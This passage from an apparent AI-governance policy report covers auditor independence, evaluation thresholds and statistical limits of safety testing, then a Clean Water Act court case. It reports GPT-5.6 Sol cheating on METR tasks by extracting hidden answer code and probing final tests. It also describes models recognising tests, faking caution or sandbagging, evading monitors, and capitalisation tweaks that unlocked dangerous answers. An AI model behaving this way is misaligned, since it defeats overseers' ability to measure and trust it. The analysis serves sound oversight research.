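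The state could charge developers a fee and choose the auditor itself. New York already charges large developers for the cost of administering its AI law. New Zealand's experience suggests that a fee alone would not be enough. Building developers there funded the Authority through fees, but it still failed to supervise the certifiers.

An assessor can have financial ties to a company beyond its audit fee. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has much more money at stake than its fee. Goodfire's findings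 are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### What the auditor can see

Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the kind of access employees have. The agreements gave them less, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

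| Assessor | What it examines | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed from reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal; the second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
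| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Some of these limits are easy to defend. Companies have good reasons to protect their trade secrets, and a full description of a company's security could help an attacker. Apollo's terms handle this fairly well. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions.

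Other limits affect what the assessors can discover and publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. A financial auditor who could interview only staff chosen by the bank would have trouble finding fraud. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, but readers still won't learn what the employee said.

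Time is another constraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More access would not have helped them much without more time.

Employees may also be wary of talking to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that this could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. Whichever account is right, other employees might now be more cautious.

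### What an auditor can certify without an accepted test

An auditor can check many facts in a developer's records without knowing how dangerous the model is. These include whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether staff responded to alerts as quickly as described in the safety case, and whether anyone has changed the model since it was tested.

Illinois's compliance audits will also deal mostly with matters of fact, though auditors will have to interpret vague promises. According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four assessors is even checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, because their agreements don't cover that.

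Apollo's assessment shows how an auditor can go further by examining narrow claims. One is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Apollo can search records for attempts and report how much it searched. Another is that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This is harder to check, because Apollo has to judge how a model would behave in situations that haven't happened.

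An auditor can give an informed opinion on whether a model is safe to release, but has no accepted standard to certify it against. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (September 2026) reported that there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent assessment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body for early 2027. A shared standard would make audits easier to compare, but if the companies write it themselves, it may require only what all three already do.

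An auditor should therefore list on the certificate which claims they checked and how. Brundage and colleagues add that the certificate should include the conditions under which it stays valid, and lapse when those conditions change. Readers could learn none of this from a one-word verdict such as "safe", much as they could not tell from a New Zealand building certificate that nobody knew how long the cladding would last.

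### Accountable and arbitrary discretion

The state AI laws create little danger of arbitrary refusals, but the federal government has come closer to requiring permission. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball, a former White House staff member, argues that a nominally voluntary federal testing programme became a licensing system in 2026. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the administration's request. Ball accepts that the fears were legitimate but objects that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

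The White House later talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for judging models' cybersecurity risks, but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends this, arguing that the science is young and that knowledge of a model's hacking abilities may be worth keeping secret. That is a good reason to keep the test questions confidential, but a weaker one to withhold the standard itself or to refuse a developer without telling it why.

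Published reasons are the most basic requirement for making such a decision accountable. If an official must publish why one model passed and another failed, other developers can see what to expect, and critics can spot inconsistencies. Some details may have to stay secret, but the official can publish the main grounds and give the developer the rest in confidence.

The person deciding also needs to be independent, meaning that neither approval nor refusal should affect their income or career. New Zealand's certifiers competed for builders' business, and OpenAI's reviewers work for OpenAI. Government officials may instead face pressure from a president who wants to reward or punish a particular company.

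Someone else must then be able to overturn the decision. Developers will want to appeal refusals, but people at risk also need a way to appeal approvals. In Chicago, neighbouring companies persuaded a court to reverse a scrap yard's permit, and the judges required the zoning board to make findings of fact. Even if a court doesn't know how dangerous a model is, it can check whether the official considered the evidence and followed the published standard.

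Liability gives experts a personal reason to be careful, because they pay if they approve something negligently. It worked badly in New Zealand, where the lawsuits came years after the approvals, insurers stopped covering the certifiers, and councils paid for other people's mistakes. It would probably work worse for an AI catastrophe, since no auditing firm could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people. The threat of losing accreditation is more useful for AI, because a regulator can act on a careless audit before anyone gets hurt.

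All of this makes bad judgements easier to correct, but it doesn't make anyone good at judging. Experts improve when they find out whether they were right. Someone who assesses a model's hacking abilities may find out within months, when criminals use similar models against real companies. New Zealand's building certifiers found out only years later, when the walls leaked. An expert who decides that a model gives a would-be bioterrorist too little help to matter may never find out, because such attacks are so rare.

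## Can an evaluation show which side of a threshold a model is on?

An evaluation can sometimes show that a model is above a capability threshold. If the threshold is the ability to break into a certain kind of computer network, a successful break-in is strong evidence that the model has reached it. It is much harder to show that a model is below a threshold, because a failed attempt may mean only that the testers chose the wrong task or gave up too soon.

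The four views differ partly over how much of this problem better tests can fix. People who want to keep outcome rules expect better tests to fix most of it. Supporters of required safeguards and of risk-management plans want protection that doesn't wait for those tests. Supporters of expert judgement think somebody will have to interpret the results even with better tests.

### What a test result has to establish

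Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 per cent or more on a biology test, because legislators think such a model could help a novice make a weapon. A developer reports a score of 40 per cent. This is good evidence that the model is safe to release without the safeguards only if four things are true:

- **The task represents the danger.** A model that can't answer half the questions really would be of little use to a novice in a laboratory.
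- **Elicitation was adequate.** Nobody could get 60 per cent out of the same model with better prompts, tools or further training.
- **The result is precise enough.** The score would still be below 50 per cent if the testers repeated the test with similar questions.
- **Behaviour in the test matches behaviour in use.** The model did not do worse because it recognised the test.

Existing law gives little help with any of these problems. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but barely explains what those are. Providers have to work out what qualifies while experts still disagree about methods.

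### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Evaluators like tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours tidy problems over the messier ones in real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance inside those companies, he concludes that models manage much shorter tasks there than the usual tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. He is a commentator arguing a case, and he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail.

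METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, has started to test for this gap. Its best-known measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task that a model would complete half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and having the model attempt the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

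The same update included tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a law set a threshold for "automating AI research", a model might be above it on a programming test and below it on a test of choosing what to investigate.

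### A trial with 153 novices

The obvious way to check whether a written test reflects the danger of biological weapons is to have people attempt laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this with 153 novices from June to August 2025. Some participants had help from AI models, and the others had only the internet. All of them attempted tasks that together modelled a method of making a virus from its genetic material.

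Only 5.2 per cent of participants with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the whole workflow, or about four people and five people respectively. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When the tasks were pooled, AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

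If a law set an "uplift" threshold of 2, the figure Anthropic used in its trials of written laboratory protocols, the best estimate of 1.4 would fall below it. But the interval runs from AI making people less successful to an uplift far above 2, so the trial can't show which side of the threshold the models were on. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6 to 12 per cent. It would also take months to organise and run, and the developer might release a better model in the meantime. The models in the 2025 trial were no longer the newest by the time its results came out.

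The trial is still the best evidence on whether the written tests are valid. Models had been doing very well on biology questions, but little of that performance carried over to novices working in a laboratory. A regulator that relied on the written scores alone would probably have overestimated how much the models helped. Novices might get more help from the same models as people get better at using AI.

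### Bringing out what a model can do

In El Filali and Bedar's example of poor elicitation, a task leaves out the location of a file, although the marking program is written as if the model knows it. A capable model then fails because of the testers' mistake. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an advanced model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and the other systems it interacts with. Testers therefore can't measure the model entirely on its own.

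Developers can help evaluators avoid such mistakes. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model (presumably one without its usual refusals), access to its raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software that runs it. Testing with this help is much better than testing the public product. But evaluators still have limited time to find a method that works, while thousands of users can keep trying for months after release.

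The results of safeguard tests also depend on small details. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave 11 models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed in formatting but not in meaning. Safety scores varied between versions by at least 5 per cent for most of the models, and by as much as 20 per cent for one. Sometimes changing lower-case letters to capitals was enough to get a dangerous answer. These were fairly small models, and another AI model marked the answers, so the figures may not apply to the most advanced systems.

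Stanovsky and colleagues compare model evaluations with car crash tests. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. There is no comparable theory for predicting how a model that has refused one version of a request will respond to another.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and the model refuses every time. If the true chance of a failure (a dangerous answer) is *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

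(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate the testers can't exclude |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers therefore need about three million attempts without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million, so they would need more attempts. Three million attempts are feasible if each is one short question. But if each used 100 million tokens, the budget Anterola and colleagues propose for a simulated network attack, the test would use 300 trillion tokens.

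Directly checking that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million would take about three million independent years of use without a catastrophe.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the testers reach three million attempts by writing 3,000 requests and trying each one 1,000 times. Whether the model fails depends largely on the request, so repetitions of the same request tend to give the same result. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repetitions and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the three million attempts count as about 30,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

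A model's average failure rate is a very poor measure of the danger from attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random. They look for a wording that works and may then share it. A model might refuse 999,999 out of a million ordinary attempts and still fail almost every time someone copies the one that got through.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a 24-hour limit

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on how it is scored. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the final tests.

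METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours.

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The outcome would depend on how the law treated uncertainty:

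| How METR treated cheating | Central estimate decides | Regulator must prove the model is over (lower bound decides) | Developer must prove the model is under (upper bound decides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure: 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Under | Under | Over |
| Discarded: 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Over | Under | Over |

If the law used the central estimate, the outcome would depend on how cheating was scored. Under the other two rules, whichever side had to prove its case, the regulator or the developer, would lose with either scoring method, because 24 hours is inside both intervals.

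The right scoring method depends on what the law is meant to prevent. If legislators are worried about a model doing long research projects unaided, they should probably not count a stolen answer as a success. But if they are worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the test has done something close to what they fear. METR also thinks the instructions and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the score without changing the model.

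METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is an expert's judgement, and an official who made a similar judgement would have to defend it without a reliable number.

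### Why the longest tasks are scarce

Measuring a model precisely near a 24-hour limit requires many tasks of about that length. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This considerably narrowed the uncertainty intervals for recent models. But if a model cheats on several of the longest tasks, evaluators may have very little usable evidence left.

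*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the general problem with a simple formula, in which a test score equals an AI model's true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise divided by the test's validity. Less valid tests therefore give noisier scores. A question contributes most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models and developers haven't trained their models on it. Questions become too easy as models improve, and only scarce and expensive experts can write harder ones. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, after eighteen months.

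This matters more for ranking the best models than for enforcing a fixed threshold. If the law sets a pass mark at the ability of a competent technician, the most useful questions separate competent technicians from weaker ones. A model that gets them all right is over the threshold, even if next year's models are better. Leaked questions are a worse problem, because a model may have memorised the answers. Regulators would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, and Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to spend too little on this, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

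### An estimate of 1.9 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is an example of the same difficulty. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the company's current policy. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by the time the threshold is reached the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

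In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR's main statistical estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that test scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent interval as 1.5 to 2.8. The central estimate is just under the threshold, which falls inside the interval. The estimate therefore can't prove which side Anthropic is on, and Anthropic would count as over the threshold only if it had to prove that it was under.

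Several choices could move the estimate by more than the missing tenth:

- **Which models to include.** Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for one released model, Haiku 5.5, had put the figure at 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.
- **Which earlier period to use.** METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.
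- **Which tasks to score.** The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR put the overall acceleration at about double but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

The unit of measurement is also a problem. An online essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but one point on a test may represent a small improvement or a large one. Saying that models are improving "twice as fast" therefore requires assuming that points at the top of the scale represent as much improvement as points lower down.

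Experts still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the confidential version, thinks it has. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This statement could matter because the policy also covers a rate that the company expects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

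Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it, so publishing everything might have improved the debate but still left the question unresolved.

### Models that recognise a test

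The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release. Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to detect laboratory tests, but a language model may recognise a test without being programmed to.

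A model that recognizes it is being tested can pass a test of how it tends to behave by pretending to be careful. It can also deliberately fail a test of ability, but it can't fake a success as long as testers catch any cheating. Recognition is therefore mainly a problem for a developer trying to show that a model is under a threshold.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve this. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to say it was in a test. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed them without saying so. When METR evaluated the same model, it saw substantial reasoning about the test environment.

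METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If the next models misbehave much less, they may be safer, or they may be better at avoiding detection. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### From a capability to a risk

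To apply a risk threshold, an assessor also has to estimate how likely the model's abilities are to lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the obstacles to doing this. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which methods those are.

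Nuclear safety is the obvious precedent. In the 1970s, reactor analysts learned to break an accident down into smaller failures, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking, estimate the chance of each, and combine the estimates. This works if people can list the main ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for an AI model with thousands of uses, and that a model's errors may also be hard to see.

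Errors also multiply along a chain of estimates. Suppose an attack has four stages, and experts put the chance of success at each stage at 10 per cent, but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If every estimate is three times too high, the chance of a successful attack is about one in 800,000. If every estimate is three times too low, it is about one in 120. These are the extremes, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but an official applying a limit of one in 10,000 could still honestly conclude that the risk is above the limit or below it.

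Multiplying the probabilities of the stages also assumes that the stages are independent, but someone skilled enough to complete the first is more likely to complete the second. Some researchers want to represent such connections with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of each event depends on the events leading to it. Researchers can then update the estimates as new test results or incidents come in. The networks still need starting figures from experts, and Jackson and colleagues say well-calibrated ones are hard to get. For now, such models are more useful for comparing two safeguards than for deciding whether a developer has met a numerical limit.

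### Where direct measurement works

Cyber security is the best counterexample to this. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well models released since 2023 do on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technical non-expert to those that need an expert. A law could use such levels directly, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that completes half of the expert tasks.

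The four conditions are much easier to meet for cyberattacks. Breaking into a test network is very similar to breaking into a real one, although a real network may have people defending it. A computer can check whether an attack worked, and testers can repeat it many times without recruiting novices or waiting for cells to grow. Real break-ins, such as the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, also show what models can do outside a test.

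This still gives regulators more confidence in a positive result than in a negative one. A model that completes an expert attack in six attempts out of ten is clearly capable of it, but one that fails all ten might, by the same calculation as before, succeed in up to a quarter of further attempts (the 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 per cent, but is accurate only for larger numbers). Testers can narrow that range simply by paying for more attempts.

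### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

When tests can't show that a model is below a threshold, a developer can assume that it is above, as OpenAI did for biological risk with GPT-5. In August 2026, OpenAI did the same for hacking with its unreleased GPT-6 Astra. The company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model if the work did not meet its strengthened controls.

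The reasoning is sound when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unrestricted would do 100 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. A developer that doesn't know which side of the threshold a model is on can still minimise expected harm by restricting it whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent.

Restricting harmless models does have drawbacks. Safeguards against biological weapons or hacking may also block a scientist working on a vaccine or someone repairing a weakness in a hospital's network. The classification also becomes less informative as it covers more models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" for both biological and cyber risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

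OpenAI then chose safeguards to suit each model's abilities. The company therefore distinguished between models after classifying them, when it judged which safeguards were enough. With Astra, likewise, OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on September 1 and still began releasing the model two days later. Only a small group of testers, chosen by the company, got access to its full hacking abilities.

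Somebody also has to decide how much doubt to accept when ruling out a capability. Nobody can rule one out with certainty, since even three million failed attempts leave a small chance that a later one would succeed. In practice, OpenAI has ruled some out. It said none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for self-improvement, although METR could not get a robust estimate of the time horizon for the most capable of them.

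A law could limit this discretion by setting a maximum acceptable chance that the model is over the threshold, such as 5 per cent, and by specifying what evidence would end the classification. For hacking, the evidence could be a fixed number of failed attacks on a specified network. There is no accepted test yet for biological weapons, so officials would mainly be deciding whether the safeguards were good enough.

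## Can an outcome rule be enforced in court?

A regulator that thinks a firm has missed a required result may have to prove it in court, where the firm can challenge the rule as well as the evidence. In 2025 San Francisco had two terms struck from its sewage permit because the Clean Water Act did not authorise them. In 1972 Chrysler and other carmakers blocked a crash standard because the government had not specified the test dummy precisely enough. In 2001 a Texas meat company defeated a Salmonella limit because the bacteria might have come from its suppliers.

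People who want to keep outcome rules can argue that all three are drafting mistakes. Those who prefer required safeguards or management plans can argue that all three show why regulators should set rules for what an inspector can see in the plant or its files. Supporters of expert judgement can add that courts often decide whether someone behaved "reasonably", which no instrument measures.

### San Francisco's sewage permit

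San Francisco's Oceanside plant treats the sewage of about a quarter of a million people. Its sewers also carry rainwater, and in a heavy storm they can bring more than the plant can treat, so raw sewage flows into the Pacific. In 2019, EPA and a California water board approved a renewed permit with two new terms, according to Silverman's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrowly Construes Permitting Program Under the Clean Water Act*. One prohibited any discharge that contributed to "a violation of any applicable water quality standard", and the other prohibited creating "pollution, contamination, or nuisance" as California law defines them.

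A water quality standard applies to the river, bay or sea that receives the discharge, for example by limiting the bacteria in seawater at a beach. An effluent limitation restricts what leaves the plant's pipe. Under the new terms, the city could have met every effluent limitation in its permit and still violated it if the sea was too dirty.

The city lost before EPA's appeals board and a federal appeals court, then went to the Supreme Court. Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA’s Ability to Protect Water* lists mining, farming and fuel industry groups among the city's allies. On March 4, 2025, the Court ruled 5–4 for the city.

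The city's broadest argument was that EPA could impose only effluent limitations. Every justice except Neil Gorsuch rejected this, so EPA may still write requirements in words, such as a duty to follow best practices. The city won on a narrower point. According to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Court held that EPA may not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into. The Court called such terms "end-result" requirements.

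### Why the majority rejected the two terms

The Clean Water Act lets EPA impose "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, read "limitation" as a restriction imposed from outside. He reasoned that if a permit only names a result, the city has to devise a plan to reach it, and the restriction comes from the city's own plan. The Federalist Society's opinion article *Textualism, the Clean Water Act, and San Francisco v. EPA* welcomes the ruling but says this reasoning rests on "a curious interpretation of a single word".

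Alito's historical argument is stronger. From 1948, federal enforcement against water pollution depended on finding out who had polluted the water. In 1965 Congress told states to set quality standards for interstate waters, but officials still had to work backwards from dirty water to a polluter. Suppose a river can take 10 tons of waste a day and three factories each release 4. Together they exceed the limit by 2 tons, but each factory can say the river would be fine if another released less. A Senate committee complained in 1971 that only one case in more than twenty years had reached court under the federal enforcement procedure.

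In 1972 Congress made it illegal to discharge a pollutant without a permit, and permits limited each discharge. The three factories might each get a limit of 3 tons, which an inspector could check at each pipe. Water quality standards stayed in the law as a guide for setting those limits. Alito concluded that Congress had deliberately dropped direct liability for the state of the water, so EPA could not bring it back through permits.

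He also relied on the Act's "permit shield", which protects permit holders from prosecution if they obey their permits. The shield would offer little protection if a city could follow every specific instruction and still be liable for the condition of the sea. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) adds that changes in water quality can take months to detect, while penalties can reach $25,000 a day. At that rate, a violation that went undetected for 100 days would cost the city $2.5 million.

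Where several plants share a body of water, one might have to pay for another's pollution. The Court called this the "multi-discharger" problem. It is a good objection to end-result terms in general, but the Federalist Society article notes that Oceanside was not such a case.

### Barrett's dissent

Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by the Court's three liberal justices. Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* quotes her as calling the majority's reading of "limitation" "wrong as a matter of ordinary English". People often set a limit by naming a result and leaving someone else to work out how to achieve it, as when a parent tells a teenager to keep the phone bill under $30.

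Barrett also read the history differently. In her view, Congress added effluent limitations in 1972 to deal with most pollution, and kept EPA's power to impose stricter limits for the remaining risk. She saw San Francisco as a good example of why EPA needed that power, because the existing limits had not prevented "discoloration, scum, and floating material, including toilet paper" in one of the city's creeks. She thought a court could strike down a term as arbitrary if it was too vague or held a city responsible for other people's pollution.

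This fits the fairness problem more closely than the majority's general rule. EPA could have kept end-result terms where one plant was clearly responsible and lost them where nobody could tell whose waste was in the water. But cities would have had to go to court to find out which kind of term they had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) thinks concern about fair enforcement and huge penalties heavily influenced the majority.

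### What the ruling leaves alone

The decision interprets one statute and does not forbid outcome rules in general. Congress could amend the Clean Water Act to authorise end-result terms, and other statutes may already allow similar ones.

Most outcome rules survive even under this Act. EPA can still limit the copper in each litre of wastewater and let the plant choose how to meet the limit. Taken literally, Alito's objection to making a permit holder "figure out what it should do" would apply to that limit too, but the Act expressly authorises limits on discharges. The practical difference is that a discharge limit is tested with a sample from the plant's own pipe rather than from the sea, where the sample may include what others released.

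The majority assumed that EPA has the expertise to tell a city in advance what it must do to protect the water. Giving those instructions also takes staff and time. EPA's backlog in renewing individual permits averaged 33 per cent nationally in October 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority* (2025). An agency that can't renew permits on time will struggle to write detailed instructions for each plant.

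### What regulators did next

In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit removed both terms and sent the permit back to EPA (*City & County of San Francisco v. USEPA*, 2025). The ruling also affected permits for construction sites, where rain washes soil and chemicals into rivers. EPA runs a general permit for these sites in three states and some other places. More than 2,600 operators join it each year, according to *EPA’s Draft 2027 Construction General Permit (CGP)* (Leary and Schaner, 2026).

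The existing permit requires operators to control discharges "as necessary to meet applicable water quality standards". In August 2026 EPA proposed replacing this with a list of things the discharge must not contain: observable solids, film, sheen, discoloration, odour, scum, foam or construction debris. An operator who sees any of them must correct the problem. A version EPA adopted in 2025 for certain federal land also prohibited "cloudiness", but EPA now wants to drop the word after builders asked what it meant on a construction site (*Proposed 2027 CGP Fact Sheet*, 2026).

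The new terms give builders clearer notice, but they are proxies. Rain can dissolve arsenic from the soil, and the water may still look clean. EPA relies on the permit's separate erosion-prevention requirements for much of the protection against dissolved pollutants.

In 2009 EPA set a numeric limit on turbidity, the cloudiness of water, which can be measured with a meter. Several parties challenged the limit, partly over the data behind it, and EPA withdrew it in 2014 as part of a settlement. So even with a measurable standard, EPA had to defend the level it chose.

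EPA had proposed removing a similar sentence from its industrial stormwater permit before the Supreme Court ruled, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Updated General Clean Water Act Industrial and Construction Permits*. But the old permit expired in February 2026 without a replacement. J. J. Keller's *EPA temporarily extends 2021 MSGP coverage* (2026) reports that EPA kept the old permit in effect for facilities already covered and let new facilities operate under its terms.

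Oregon's industrial stormwater permit no longer bans discharges that cause or contribute to a breach of water quality standards. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Navigating Oregon’s New 1200-Z Industrial Stormwater Discharge General Permit*, the state removed the ban without deciding whether Oregon law would allow it to stay. The permit still requires a firm to take corrective action if its discharge contributes to a breach, and much of the old duty may therefore survive.

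Dischargers are also trying to extend the ruling. Inside EPA's *Groups Seek To Apply CWA Permit Case To 401 Certification Conditions* (2025) describes wastewater groups using it against a San Diego plant's permit and against the conditions that states attach when they certify federal permits.

San Francisco's city attorney called the decision "narrow". Deborah Sivas, an environmental law professor at Stanford, told the public broadcaster KQED that every permit with a similar backstop was in jeopardy. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Misses the Reality of EPA Clean Water Act Permits* predicted that agencies would delete only a few lines, but warned that permits might protect water less well because nobody could write specific enough conditions for every plant. The new drafts support the prediction about deleted lines, but it will take longer to find out whether the water gets dirtier.

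### A crash test that depended on the dummy

In the early 1970s the US Department of Transportation wanted cars to protect people who did not wear seat belts. Its standard limited the forces that a dummy's head, chest and thighs could experience when a car hit a barrier at up to 30 miles an hour. The car had to meet these limits without the occupant doing anything. Manufacturers could choose how, although air bags were the obvious method.

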